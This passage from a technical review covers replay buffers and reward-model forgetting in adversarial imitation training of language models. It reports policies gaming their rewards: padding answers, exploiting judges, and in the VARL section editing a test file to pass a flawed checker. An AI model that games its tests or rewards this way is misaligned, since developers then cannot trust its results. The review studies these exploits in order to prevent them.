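Early discriminators were better at recognizing poor behavior, and late ones at recognizing skilled behavior. The final discriminators were so bad at recognizing poor behavior that they gave it higher rewards than skilled behavior. The examples were fixed, as in Thanh-Tung and Tran's test on handwritten digits, so this is better evidence of forgetting than the table in *ColdGANs*. But the examples came from a separate policy, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how the discriminators would have scored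 the GAIL policy's own past behavior.

Luo and colleagues also list a buffer for ordinary GAIL that holds 100,000 samples, or ten iterations' worth. If the discriminator in this experiment used this buffer, keeping a short window of recent behavior did not prevent the forgetting.

Yet the forgetting did not stop the policy from learning. By the time the discriminator could no longer recognize poor behavior, the policy had stopped producing it. In HalfCheetah, the GAIL policy earned an average return of 4,252, compared with 3,930 for the expert it imitated. In Luo and colleagues' three other simulations, GAIL policies also came close to the expert or slightly exceeded it.

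Forgetting may be normal once the policy has succeeded. Olsson and colleagues trained a GAN on a simple statistical distribution, which the generator had mastered by iteration 8,000. Discriminators from then on gave no useful judgments, even of early generators. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) explains that this can happen because a discriminator that should output ½ for every input can do so without retaining anything it has learned.

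Olsson and colleagues solved the problem by using discriminators from a different GAN, which had trained against ten past generators. They chose the ten by reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. These discriminators could still judge early generators after their own generator had become nearly perfect. A drop in accuracy on all old outputs late in training is therefore a reason not to reuse the reward model elsewhere, but it doesn't necessarily mean there is a problem with the policy.

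### Why a sawtooth does not show cycling

In adversarial training, the reward and the reward model's accuracy often rise and fall in a sawtooth pattern. This pattern alone does not establish cycling, because a policy that keeps finding new exploits produces the same curve.

In the worked example above, the reward model's accuracy on current responses, measured before and after each update, runs 90%, 55%, 88%, 52%, 86%, 55%, 85%. If the policy had invented citations in round 4 instead of padding its responses, this curve could be identical, because the reward model had never been trained on that failure, but the grid would differ. Accuracy on the round 1 responses might stay at 84% or more throughout, and none of the earlier reward models would recognize the round 4 responses.

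*Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* trained a classifier on a series of tasks for 1,000 iterations each, and the classifier's accuracy fell almost to 50% at every switch. Most of these drops aren't evidence of forgetting, because the next task was new. But accuracy also dropped substantially when the classifier returned to the first task at iteration 10,000, which does show forgetting.

When Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write biomedical abstracts without a replay buffer, both reward and judge accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern. They suggest that the policy raised its reward by learning features that fooled the judge, and that the judge then learned to recognize those features. Cai and colleagues' poetry runs also oscillated. In both cases, it is unclear whether the exploits were old or new.

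The training setup may also have contributed to the sawtooth. Bou and colleagues skipped updates to the judge, up to 50 in a row, while its average recent accuracy was above 75%. During a pause, the policy trains against a fixed judge, so the judge's accuracy should fall until updates resume, which could produce a sawtooth even without forgetting.

Their final experiment is more informative because they also tracked the judge's accuracy on old outputs. The policy, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only the titles. The judge had 235 billion parameters. In each update it trained on 1,024 current outputs and 512 from a replay buffer, all paired with real abstracts. The *replay share*, the fraction of negatives from the buffer, was one third.

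The judge's accuracy on current outputs repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on replayed outputs stayed high. This fits a series of new exploits better than cycling, because the judge should have recognized failures that were already in the buffer. Bou and colleagues also report that the policy kept using some features after they stopped fooling the judge, so it was adding to its earlier strategies instead of switching between them.

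The high accuracy on replayed outputs is limited evidence against forgetting, because the judge was still training on outputs from the buffer. The buffer also covered only the last 500 batches, so at step 2,000 it held nothing from before about step 1,500. The judge could have forgotten the earliest failures without any effect on the curve. Measuring its accuracy on outputs saved from the whole run and never used for training would have tested this.

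Training made the policy's abstracts harder to tell from real ones. Five language models, each asked to pick out the generated abstract from a pair, chose the real one by mistake about 35% of the time, up from at most 4% before training. Biomedical experts made this mistake 55% of the time, up from 44%. But these results don't show how much replay contributed, because Bou and colleagues did not repeat the run without it. They also calculated rewards with a slowly updated average of the judge's weights, which they had not done in their other experiments.

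The other four tasks used no replay, and training still worked when the judge was large enough. These tasks were multiplication, biomedical abstracts, writing arithmetic expressions that reach a target number, and working out chemical formulas. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 0.878 on the arithmetic-expression task and reached 81.6% accuracy on chemical formulas, compared with 0.858 and 67.9% for a policy rewarded by an exact checker. Runs with smaller judges leveled off or got worse on the arithmetic-expression task. Forgetting could be one reason, but a small judge may also be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones.

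### Counting failure modes over time

Researchers studying coevolution, in which two populations adapt to each other, ran into the same problem with sawtooth curves. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as a measure of progress, because the opponents change too. The plot might look the same whether a population is improving, cycling or drifting at random.

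Researchers in competitive coevolution test each generation's best player against all earlier opponents and shade the results in a grid. Steady progress produces a smooth gradient, and regular cycling produces diagonal bands. Of 22 published grids that Cartlidge and Bullock found, ten had an irregular pattern like tartan, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands. Irregular cycling can produce the tartan pattern, but so can random drift.

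Cartlidge and Bullock therefore recommend recording specific events alongside the grid. They evolved two populations of 20 players to play rock–paper–scissors over 256 generations. They marked every generation in which the best player in one population chose paper more than 66% of the time, or the best player in the other chose rock that often. The sequence of marks repeated about every 40 generations.

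For a language model, the equivalent is to count failure modes in each saved set. Each failure needs a test that stays the same throughout the run, such as a length limit, a phrase search or a fixed classifier. The reward model being trained can't serve as the test, because it may have forgotten a failure by the time that failure returns. One return might be a coincidence, so the same sequence of failures has to repeat to show cycling.

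The sets also need to be large enough to show that a failure has gone. If it still occurs in 1% of responses, a set of 200 will contain no examples about 13% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 responses suggests that the true rate is below about 0.3%. When developers notice a failure mode late in training, they can search the earlier sets to check whether it is new.

### Training a fresh policy on the final reward model

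The grid tests the reward model only on saved outputs. A harder test is to freeze the final reward model and use it to train a new policy from the original starting point. The new policy begins with outputs similar to those from early in the first run, which the reward model may no longer score correctly. Optimization then pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

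A poor result doesn't prove forgetting, because policies also learn to exploit frozen reward models that have forgotten nothing. If the new policy adopts padding that the first policy had abandoned, the reward model has probably forgotten to penalize it. If the new policy finds an exploit that never appeared in the first run, ordinary over-optimization is more likely. To find out whether replay helps, developers can run the same test on two reward models, one trained with historical negatives and one without. They need an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings or an exact checker, because the frozen reward model may rate bad responses highly.

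Luo and colleagues ran this test in their four simulations. GAIL's final discriminator did not bring any new policy up to the expert's level, even though the original policies trained with it had done about as well as the expert. Averaging the rewards from discriminators saved throughout training worked better. Their full method also hides information about the simulation's physics from the discriminator, and with it new policies matched the expert in three of the four simulations. In HalfCheetah, a new policy could learn from the averaged discriminators even without hiding that information, which suggests that the final discriminator failed there because of forgetting.

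They also tested a version of GAIL with replay, which stored all past behavior and drew its negatives from the whole buffer. To compare the rewards, they trained new policies in simulations with altered gravity and measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. Replay raised this agreement from 26% to 65% for a simulated four-legged robot, from 60% to 74% for a walking robot, and from 70% to 75% for a hopping robot, but lowered it from 63% to 33% in HalfCheetah. New policies still failed to learn from the replay version's reward, but the altered gravity makes it hard to tell how much of that failure forgetting caused.

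## How old outputs change the reward that is learned

Adding old outputs to the negatives changes the scores that even a perfectly trained reward model would give, because those scores depend on how common each response is among the negatives. Replay can restore the penalty for old failures this way, but it can also push the policy past the demonstrator.

### The ideal score with replay

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the current policy gives response y to prompt x, and h(y | x) for the share of y among the stored responses to that prompt. If a fraction ρ of the negatives comes from the buffer, the negatives follow the mixture

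q(y | x) = (1 − ρ) π(y | x) + ρ h(y | x)

Ma and colleagues put this mixture into the formula for the ideal score:

r*(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / ((1 − ρ) π(y | x) + ρ h(y | x)) ] + c(x)

As before, p is the demonstrator's distribution, and c(x) depends only on the prompt. The examples below set c(x) to zero. When ρ = 0, the formula gives the latest-only score.

The mixture q is always at least (1 − ρ)π. Replay can raise a score by at most log(1/(1 − ρ)), which is 0.69 when ρ = 0.5, but it can lower a score by any amount.

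### A perfect reward model with no memory

The latest-only score depends only on the demonstrator and the current policy. A reward model that learned this score perfectly would still drop its penalty for an old failure, so forgetting comes from the score itself as well as from the weaknesses of neural networks.

Suppose a prompt has three kinds of response. The policy previously padded 30% of its answers, but it has almost stopped and now relies on a different shortcut. The demonstrator pads 1% of the time. The last column uses ρ = 0.5.

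| Response | Demonstrator | Current policy | Old outputs | Latest-only score | Score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| New shortcut | 0.09 | 0.3999 | 0.20 | −1.49 | −1.20 |
| Padded answer | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 4.61 | −2.71 |

Under latest-only training, the padded answer gets the highest score, log(0.01/0.0001) = log 100 ≈ 4.6. With replay, it gets the lowest score because it makes up about 15% of the negatives.

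The latest-only score is correct for the latest outputs. The policy pads a hundred times less often than the demonstrator, so the reward encourages more padding, and the score reaches zero when the policy pads 1% of its answers. But the policy may go well past 1% before the reward model updates. If padding jumped back to 30%, its ideal score would fall to −3.4 and the policy would stop padding again, so it would cycle even though the reward model was always right about the latest outputs.

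A small replay share can be enough to prevent this. In the example, padding scores 1.17 with ρ = 0.01 and −1.10 with ρ = 0.1, and its score crosses zero at about ρ = 0.03. Replay has less effect if the failure is rare in the buffer. If padding made up only 3% of the stored outputs, it would score −0.41 even with ρ = 0.5.

If the demonstrator never pads, the formula gives padding a score of minus infinity with or without replay, provided the negatives contain any padding. Replay then matters because it changes how many padded examples the reward model trains on. The current policy supplies almost no padded negatives, but if half the negatives come from a buffer in which 30% of answers are padded, about 150 of every 1,000 negatives will be padded.

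### Smaller swings in the reward

Replay also makes the ideal score less sensitive to changes in the policy. In the earlier example from Ma and colleagues, the demonstrator gives A 80% of the time and the policy 20%, so the latest-only gap between A and B is 2.77. If the stored outputs are split evenly and ρ = 0.5, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to

log [ (0.8/0.35) / (0.2/0.65) ] ≈ 2.01

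If the policy overshoots to 90% A, the latest-only gap falls by 3.58, to −0.81. Replay with the same stored outputs gives a gap of 0.54, a fall of only 1.47.

GRPO removes this benefit when there are only two scores, because a gap of 2.77 gives the same advantages as a gap of 2.01. With more kinds of response, replay can still affect the policy by changing the order and relative spacing of their scores, as it does for the padded answer in the table.

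In the example, the reward learned with replay also keeps pushing the policy toward A after the policy already gives A too often. When the policy gives A 90% of the time, the gap with replay is still positive.

### Pushing the policy past the demonstrator

Suppose the policy already matches the demonstrator, with 80% A and 20% B, but the stored outputs are 20% A and 80% B. If the negatives come only from the latest policy, the reward gap between A and B is zero, so the reward doesn't push the policy to change. With ρ = 0.5, the negatives are split evenly between A and B, and the gap is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The reward then pushes the policy beyond 80% A because the stored outputs contain too little A.

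The reward stops pushing when the whole mixture matches the demonstrator, so that q = p. Solving for the policy gives

π = (p − ρh) / (1 − ρ)

With these stored outputs and ρ = 0.1, the policy would have to give A 87% of the time. With ρ = 0.25, it would have to give A every time. For any larger ρ, the solution is above 100%, so the policy would always be under pressure to drop B completely. A KL penalty could stop the policy before it does so.

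A policy that never gives B is an improvement if B is an occasional mistake by the demonstrator. But if B is a good alternative answer, the policy loses variety and may not get it back.

GRPO can make the bias worse, because it can turn even a small gap into large advantages.

In robot control, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noted in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a discriminator trained from a replay buffer compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies instead of the latest one. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* that this does not guarantee successful imitation, especially when the data in the buffer differ greatly from what the current policy produces. Their method gives older data less weight. After training, it keeps the whole weighted collection of policies and picks one at random for each episode, so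 the mixture that acts is the same one that was trained to match the expert.

Another solution adds the old outputs to the positives as well as the negatives. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, did this with a share of 0.1. Applied to a reward model, the ideal score becomes

log [ ((1 − ρ)p + ρh) / ((1 − ρ)π + ρh) ]

This is zero for every response when π = p, so there is no pressure to overshoot. But it also removes most of the penalty for old failures. In the table above, the padded answer would score 0.03, well below the latest-only score of 4.61 but above the new shortcut's −0.73. Its score is near zero because padded answers are labeled good and bad almost equally often.

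### When the bias fades

How long the bias lasts depends on how long the buffer keeps outputs. Suppose the policy outputs A 20% of the time for 100 iterations, then switches to the demonstrator's rate of 80% and stays there. The gap between the ideal scores for A and B should be zero throughout, but with ρ = 0.5 it changes as follows:

| Iterations since the switch | Buffer of the last 20 iterations | Buffer of all outputs so far |
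|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 900 | 0 | 0.18 |

With a moving window, the bias from old outputs disappears once they have left the window. If sampling is uniform over the whole run, early outputs lose influence only as new ones accumulate.

A real policy would respond to the reward instead of staying at 80% A. If it could always move immediately to the point where the mixture matches the demonstrator, the full buffer would make it give A every time for about 100 iterations. The extra A outputs would then start to balance the early outputs, and the policy's rate of A would fall to about 85% by iteration 400 and 81% by iteration 1,000. This recovery assumes that the policy can start producing B again.

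*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this trade-off for reward updates that give equal weight to data from the last N policies. In its bound, the error from outdated data grows in proportion to N − 1, while the error from having too few samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The best N is larger when the task has more possible situations, and smaller when each update collects more new data.

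They proved that training still converges if N, the number of iterations the window covers, grows more slowly than √K, where K is the total number of iterations. Their policy changes by at most about 1/√K per iteration, so it changes by at most about N/√K across the window. That bound shrinks toward zero in long runs, so the window ends up containing policies nearly the same as the current one.

The proof covers small tasks whose states and actions can be listed in a table, not neural networks. In a simple navigation task, training with a window of the last 32 policies matched the expert after about 1,000 steps of interaction. Training with only the latest policy needed 10,000 steps even in the smallest room, and windows longer than 32 added little. Chen and colleagues report that keeping all past policies also works in practice, although their proof does not cover it.

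Short windows are common. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew negatives from the previous 20 iterations because the reward could "forget" the signal it had given earlier policies. Ma and colleagues' buffer covered 16 steps of a 748-step run. Such windows limit the bias, but if a failure returns after 50 steps, the earlier examples of it are no longer in the buffer.

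### What the theory of persistent negatives proves

Ma and colleagues prove two results about replay, which they call persistent negatives. One concerns the loss on old outputs. The loss is an average over negatives, so

total loss = (1 − ρ) × (loss on current outputs) + ρ × (loss on old outputs)

Neither part of the loss can be negative, so the total is at least ρ times the loss on old outputs. If ρ = 0.5 and the total is 0.2, the loss on old outputs is at most 0.4. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a model with a loss of 0.4 or less must still recognize old outputs to some extent. With ρ = 0.01, the same total would allow a loss of up to 20 on old outputs, so it would not show that the model recognizes them at all.

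This result follows from the definition of the mixture. It holds for any set of scores and does not show that training will reach a low total loss. It also becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once the current outputs are indistinguishable from demonstrations, the loss on them cannot fall below 0.69. With ρ = 0.5, the total is then at least 0.35, so the guaranteed upper limit on the old loss cannot be lower than 0.69. Because the old loss is an average, it can also be low even when the reward model no longer penalizes a rare failure.

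Ma and colleagues also show that replay can add curvature to the loss, so the loss rises more steeply when the scores of old outputs drift from their best values. But replay also reduces the weight on current outputs to 1 − ρ. Their batch size is fixed at 256, so with ρ = 0.5 the reward model gets half as many examples of a new exploit in each update as it would without replay.

The other result is that replay can make the reward model more accurate. Accuracy here means low mean squared error, which is the variance of the learned scores across training runs plus the square of their average bias. Replay adds bias because it changes the ideal score, so it helps only if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias. The proposition assumes that it does, and that latest-only training has no bias. The conclusion follows from these assumptions by arithmetic, so the result gives a condition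 under which replay helps, but no evidence that real training meets it.

The condition can be hard to meet. When the policy already matches the demonstrator and replay creates a gap of 1.39, the squared bias is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.39² ≈ 0.31, so the variance has to fall by more than that. In the example where the gap falls from 2.77 to 2.01, the variance has to fall by more than 0.09.

The proposition is also of little use for measuring forgetting. It measures error against the latest-only score, so if replay keeps the score of an old failure low, that counts as an error. It also weights each response by how often the current policy produces it, so responses it rarely produces have little effect. In the table of three responses, replay lowers the score for padding by more than 7 points, but this adds only about 0.006 to the squared bias.

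Replay may lower variance. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, showed that a ratio of two distributions is harder to estimate when its largest value is high. In the table, replay reduces the largest ratio of demonstrations to negatives from 100 to 1.6. However, Yamada and colleagues studied a different kind of estimator, and reusing outputs from a buffer adds less information than drawing fresh samples would.

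### Importance weighting

Developers can train on old outputs and still aim for the latest-only score by giving each output a weight. This is called importance weighting. If L(y) is the loss when response y is the negative, the average loss over the current policy's outputs is

Σ π(y | x) L(y) = Σ h(y | x) × [ π(y | x) / h(y | x) ] × L(y)

The right-hand side is an average over stored outputs, with each loss multiplied by π/h. If the buffer contains every response that the current policy can give, the loss is the same as in latest-only training, so the ideal score is again log(p/π).

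Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues give this correction in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* but leave it out of their method. They explain that the probabilities are hard to estimate, that the weights could make updates very noisy, and that training worked well without the correction.

A language model can calculate the probability of any response, but its weights are noisier. The weight for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios, and *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length. Suppose each token's ratio is independently 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The average squared ratio is 1.01 for one token, so the average squared weight for a 500-token response is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145.

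This reduces the *effective sample size*, which *PipelineRL* (2025) describes as the number of current-policy samples that would be as useful as the weighted ones. In the example, 1,000 stored responses would be as useful as about seven fresh ones. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains that a few samples with very large weights can dominate the average.

Weighting each output against the whole mixture avoids extreme weights. Yamada and colleagues' bound on ratios of this kind implies that π/q is never more than 1/(1 − ρ), or 2 when ρ = 0.5. But calculating q requires the probability of each response under every policy in the buffer. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) averaged over past policies in this way for robots, whose controllers were simple enough that the calculation took little computation. Doing the same for a language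 model would require storing old checkpoints and running them again.

Importance weights would defeat the purpose of historical negatives even if they were easy to compute and stable, because they leave old failures with almost no influence on the reward model. In the padding example, a stored padded answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.3, so it counts for one three-thousandth as much as an ordinary negative. Importance weighting makes sense for developers who want more data about the current policy, but those who want the reward model to keep penalizing old failures have to accept some bias.

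### Removing the policy from the reward

A different correction keeps the old outputs at full weight. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, built the known probability of each negative into the discriminator:

D(y) = exp(f(y)) / [ exp(f(y)) + q(y) ]

The best discriminator outputs p/(p + q), so the best f is log p regardless of which negatives are used. In the padding example, f would be log 0.01 ≈ −4.6 both before and after the policy stopped padding. Old outputs would give the network more examples to learn from without changing its target.

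This is attractive in theory but difficult with long outputs. Fu and colleagues tested a version that scored whole sequences of robot actions, and it failed on all but the simplest task. In HalfCheetah, it earned −671, compared with 1,839 for a version that scored one action at a time. Language models pose a similar problem because a typical 500-token response might have a log-probability of around −500, and the network would have to predict such numbers accurately enough to rank responses that differ by only a few points.

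### Why the policy still trains on fresh outputs

Ma and colleagues use old outputs only to train the reward model, so those outputs affect the policy only by changing the scores that fresh responses receive.

A comparison between a demonstration and an old output remains valid after the policy changes, because the labels depend only on where the responses came from. A policy update, however, estimates how to improve the current policy's average reward, and old responses give the wrong average unless importance weights correct it.

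GRPO uses a milder version of these weights, with a separate ratio for each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO's clipping excludes from the update responses that are too far from the current policy. Many old failures would then be useless for training the policy, because clipping sets a token's gradient to zero if the response has a negative advantage and the policy has already made that token much less likely. The reward model can still learn from these responses to keep their scores low.

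Other methods also let policies learn from old data. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, the policy also trains from the buffer, using a second network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. For language models, Shen and colleagues replaced clipping with a smooth function that reduces extreme weights. Training remained stable when they divided each batch of responses into as many as 64 successive updates. Those responses were fairly recent, whereas a buffer may hold outputs from hundreds of updates earlier.

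## Building the buffer: what to keep, for how long and in what share

The buffer's design determines which old failures the reward model keeps training on, and how often. Two kinds of buffer are common. A *FIFO buffer* (first in, first out) discards its oldest entries first, so it keeps only the most recent ones. A *reservoir buffer* has a fixed size and holds a uniform random sample of everything collected so far.

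The table compares six published designs. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, VARL, for tasks that have both an exact checker and demonstrations.

| Design | Task | Replay share | What the buffer covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues (AIRL) | Robot control | Old and new drawn from one pool | Last 20 iterations |
| Scialom and colleagues (ColdGANs) | Summaries and questions | 1% | Recent training steps |
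| Cai and colleagues (RARO) | Arithmetic, mathematics, poems | Half | All past outputs |
| Ma and colleagues (persistent negatives) | Chat | Half | Last 16 steps (4,096 entries) |
| Damani and colleagues (VARL) | Bug fixes, stories, arithmetic | Half from a reservoir, half from a FIFO buffer | Whole run, plus the most recent outputs |
| Bou and colleagues (RAL) | Grant abstracts | One third | Last 500 batches (512,000 outputs) |

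### What an entry holds

Ma et al. and Cai et al. store the prompt, the demonstration and the policy's output together. The pairwise loss needs all three because scores are only comparable between responses to the same prompt. Cross-entropy doesn't need pairs, but Bou et al. still match each replayed output with the real abstract for the same title. Otherwise the old negatives could cover different topics from the positives, and the judge could separate them by topic.

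A buffer entry only has to contain the text that the reward model takes as input. The judge that Bou and colleagues trained is not given the policy's reasoning, so a buffer for it can omit the reasoning. For stories, the input to the VARL discriminator is a short description of plot, style and tone written by another language model. Storing the description avoids generating it again.

Buffer entries should leave out the reward model's old verdict. In RARO, the critic reasons about a stored pair and then judges it again each time the pair is replayed. The step number is worth keeping because it lets developers check how old the replayed outputs are.

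### Which outputs enter

The simplest rule is to admit everything to the buffer, as Cai and colleagues do. Bou and colleagues leave out malformed responses, and Damani and colleagues leave out responses that fail the checker. In both cases, the excluded responses get a reward of zero regardless of the reward model's score, so the model doesn't need to learn to score them.

Developers who already know about a failure can store only examples of that failure. In the earlier padding example, the demonstrator pads 1% of answers, the current policy pads almost none, and 30% of the answers in the buffer are padded. To lower the ideal score for padding to −0.7, this buffer has to supply about 7% of the negatives. A buffer that holds only padded answers needs to supply just 2%, or about 5 negatives in 256. The smaller share leaves more room for fresh outputs and distorts the other scores less, but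 a buffer of only padded answers doesn't protect against failures that nobody has noticed.

### How a reservoir works

A reservoir with room for C outputs follows three rules:

1. Store the first C outputs.
2. When output number n arrives after that, pick a random whole number j from 1 to n.
3. If j is C or less, put the new output in slot j and discard the old one. Otherwise, discard the new output.

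The new output therefore enters with probability C/n. An output that is already stored loses its place with probability 1/n. If it had a C/(n − 1) chance of being in the buffer before this step, its chance is now

C/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = C/n

An earlier output is as likely to be in the buffer as the new one. The same argument applies at every step, so all outputs from the run are equally likely to be in the buffer, and the procedure does not require the run's length in advance.

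With 4,096 slots and 256 outputs per step, the reservoir is full after 16 steps. By step 1,000, only about four of each step's 256 outputs enter it. A reservoir is therefore slow to pick up new failures and has to be combined with fresh outputs or a FIFO buffer.

### How long a failure stays in the buffer

Suppose a failure appears in every output from step 101 to step 150 and then disappears. The run produces 256 outputs per step, and the reward model trains on 256 negatives per step, half of them from the buffer. The table shows how many of those negatives contain the failure on average.

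| Buffer | After step 160 | After step 600 | After step 1,000 | After step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 16 steps | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last 500 steps | 40 | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform sample of all steps | 40 | 10.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

The 16-step buffer loses its last example of the failure at step 166, and the 500-step buffer at step 650. If the failure returns later, neither buffer will have any earlier examples left for training the reward model. The uniform sample never drops the failure completely, but the failure's share shrinks as the history grows. At step 1,000 it makes up 5% of the history, which gives 128 × 0.05 = 6.4 examples per batch on average. At step 5,000 it makes up 1%, which gives 1.3.

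That dilution can eventually remove the penalty. If the demonstrator shows the failure 1% of the time and the current policy almost never does, the failure's ideal score is negative only while the failure makes up more than 1% of the negatives. Its share stays above 1% until about step 2,500. After that, even a perfect reward model would give the failure a positive score, although a much smaller one than under latest-only training.

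A reservoir's size doesn't change these averages, but it matters for rare failures. If the failure had affected only 2% of outputs during those 50 steps, it would make up 0.1% of the history at step 1,000. A reservoir of 4,096 would then hold about four examples, with a 2% chance of holding none. By step 5,000, that chance would be 44%.

A small reservoir also replays the same outputs many times. An output that enters early and survives to step 1,000 is drawn about 31 times, so the reward model might memorize its text instead of learning to recognize the failure. In a FIFO buffer, the average number of draws per output equals replay draws per step divided by outputs added per step, regardless of capacity. Ma and colleagues draw 128 and add 256, and Bou and colleagues draw 512 and add 1,024. Both designs replay an output 0.5 times on average, and many outputs are never replayed.

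Short windows therefore smooth the reward and cover failures that return quickly, but only a long memory guards against older failures. In very long runs, sampling that memory uniformly isn't enough either, and developers may need to reserve part of each batch for known failures, which none of the six designs does.

### Which stored outputs to draw

Ma et al. and Bou et al. sample uniformly from their buffers. Ma et al. also describe two weighted sampling rules from exploratory runs but give no results for them.

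One rule favors recent outputs by giving each output a weight of e^(−0.001 × age), with age in steps. In a 16-step buffer this has almost no effect, because the oldest output still has 98.5% of the newest one's weight. Applied to a full history, the rule would cause old outputs to be sampled less often. In the example above, the failure would appear 4.2 times per batch at step 1,000 instead of 6.4, and only about once every 20 batches at step 5,000.

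The other rule favors outputs that had a high loss when they entered the buffer. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, an output that scored 3 points below its demonstration has a weight of 0.05, and one that scored 1 point above has a weight of 1.31, 27 times as much. Ma and colleagues also describe a milder version that takes the square root of the weight, which reduces the ratio to about 5.

Weighting by loss favors outputs that the reward model once scored too high, which is useful if they were exploits. However, each weight is fixed when the output is stored. If the reward model correctly gave a padded answer a low score then but would score it too high now, the answer still keeps its low weight. Fixing this would require rescoring the buffer periodically.

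### The replay share

To see n examples of a failure in each batch of B negatives, when the failure makes up a fraction f of the buffer, the replay share has to be

ρ = n / (B × f)

If a failure fills 5% of the buffer, ρ must be about 0.16 for a batch of 256 negatives to contain two examples of it on average. With the 1% share in *ColdGANs*, the failure would appear about once every eight batches. A share of one half gives more than six examples per batch, but it strengthens the push past the demonstrator.

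The downside of a large share also depends on whether old outputs replace fresh ones or are added to them. Ma and colleagues replace fresh outputs, so their runs with and without replay train on the same number of comparisons, but the replay runs include fewer fresh ones. Bou and colleagues add old outputs, so the judge trains on just as many fresh examples, but its batch is 50% larger.

Replacing part of the batch with old outputs is better for testing whether replay works. If old outputs are added to the batch instead, an improvement might come from the extra data, as it may have for Wolf and colleagues. Adding makes more sense once developers have decided to use replay and have enough compute.

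### VARL's two buffers

VARL has the most elaborate buffer of the six. The policy's reward is the discriminator's probability that a response is a demonstration, multiplied by 1 if the response passes the checker and by 0 if it fails. An incorrect response therefore gets no reward, however closely it resembles the demonstrations.

Damani and colleagues train the discriminator alone for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn. They then sample eight responses to each of 128 prompts per step and take one random response per prompt as a possible negative. Responses that pass the checker go into two buffers, a FIFO buffer that keeps the most recent ones and a reservoir that keeps a sample from the whole run. Half of the discriminator's negatives come from each buffer.

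The FIFO buffer supplies the fresh outputs, so there is no separate source for them. Each step adds at most 128 negatives, while a balanced batch of 1,024 examples needs 512, or 256 from each buffer. Even the FIFO half must therefore include outputs from at least one earlier step. The filter reduces the supply further, since a policy that passes the checker 20% of the time provides only a fifth as many negatives.

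Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch falls below 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong for the policy to learn from. Excluding replayed outputs from this measurement is important, and Bou and colleagues also do so with their 75% threshold. Suppose their judge is right about 65% of current examples and 98% of replayed ones. If replayed examples made up a third of the measurement, the judge's combined accuracy would be 76%, which is above the threshold, so updates would stop just when the policy had found something new that fools it.

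With VARL, bug-fixing accuracy rose from 50% to 65% while the edits stayed about as small as human ones, whereas a policy trained with the checker alone rewrote programs from scratch. For stories, the win rate against human writers rose from 2% to 22%. The arithmetic task had a deliberately flawed checker, which the policy could pass by editing the test file. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated in about 1% of responses. Policies fine-tuned on the demonstrations and then trained with only the flawed checker cheated more than 96% of the time.

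Damani and colleagues report no run without the buffers, so it is unclear how much the buffers contributed. The arithmetic results suggest they may have helped. Cheating increased around step 30, then fell to almost zero. Cheating responses pass the flawed checker, so they would have entered both buffers. A tenth of the demonstrations also contained cheating, a higher rate than the final policy's. Under latest-only training, a perfect discriminator would therefore have favored cheating once the policy cheated less often than the demonstrations.

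Old examples in the reservoir may have kept the score for cheating low. The accuracy threshold may also have done so, by freezing the discriminator while it still penalized cheating. Or cheating may have scored low because the policy's way of cheating looked different from the demonstrator's.

In another of their experiments, the discriminator read whole stories instead of short descriptions. It relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. The buffers were apparently in place in this run too. If so, replay did not prevent these swings, even in a feature as simple as length. The runs lasted only about 117 to 195 steps, so they could not test whether a reservoir protects against failures from thousands of steps earlier.

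### Old outputs that were good

Training labels some good answers in the buffer as negatives. The ideal score accounts for this, so the main harm is wasted data. If 90% of the negatives are as good as the demonstrations, only about 26 comparisons in a batch of 256 include a negative with a real fault. From the rest, the reward model can only learn to recognize superficial differences between the policy and the demonstrator.

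When the policy is improving, this problem affects fresh outputs more than old ones. Early outputs contain more real faults, which is another argument for keeping them in the buffer for a long time.

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) used a method called AGILE to train an agent to move colored blocks around a grid, following instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The reward model's positives were pictures of completed tasks, and its negatives came from a buffer of the agent's own experience. As the agent improved, more of these negatives were completed tasks with the wrong label, which made the reward model less accurate and the agent worse. To deal with these false negatives, AGILE dropped the negatives that the reward model scored highest.

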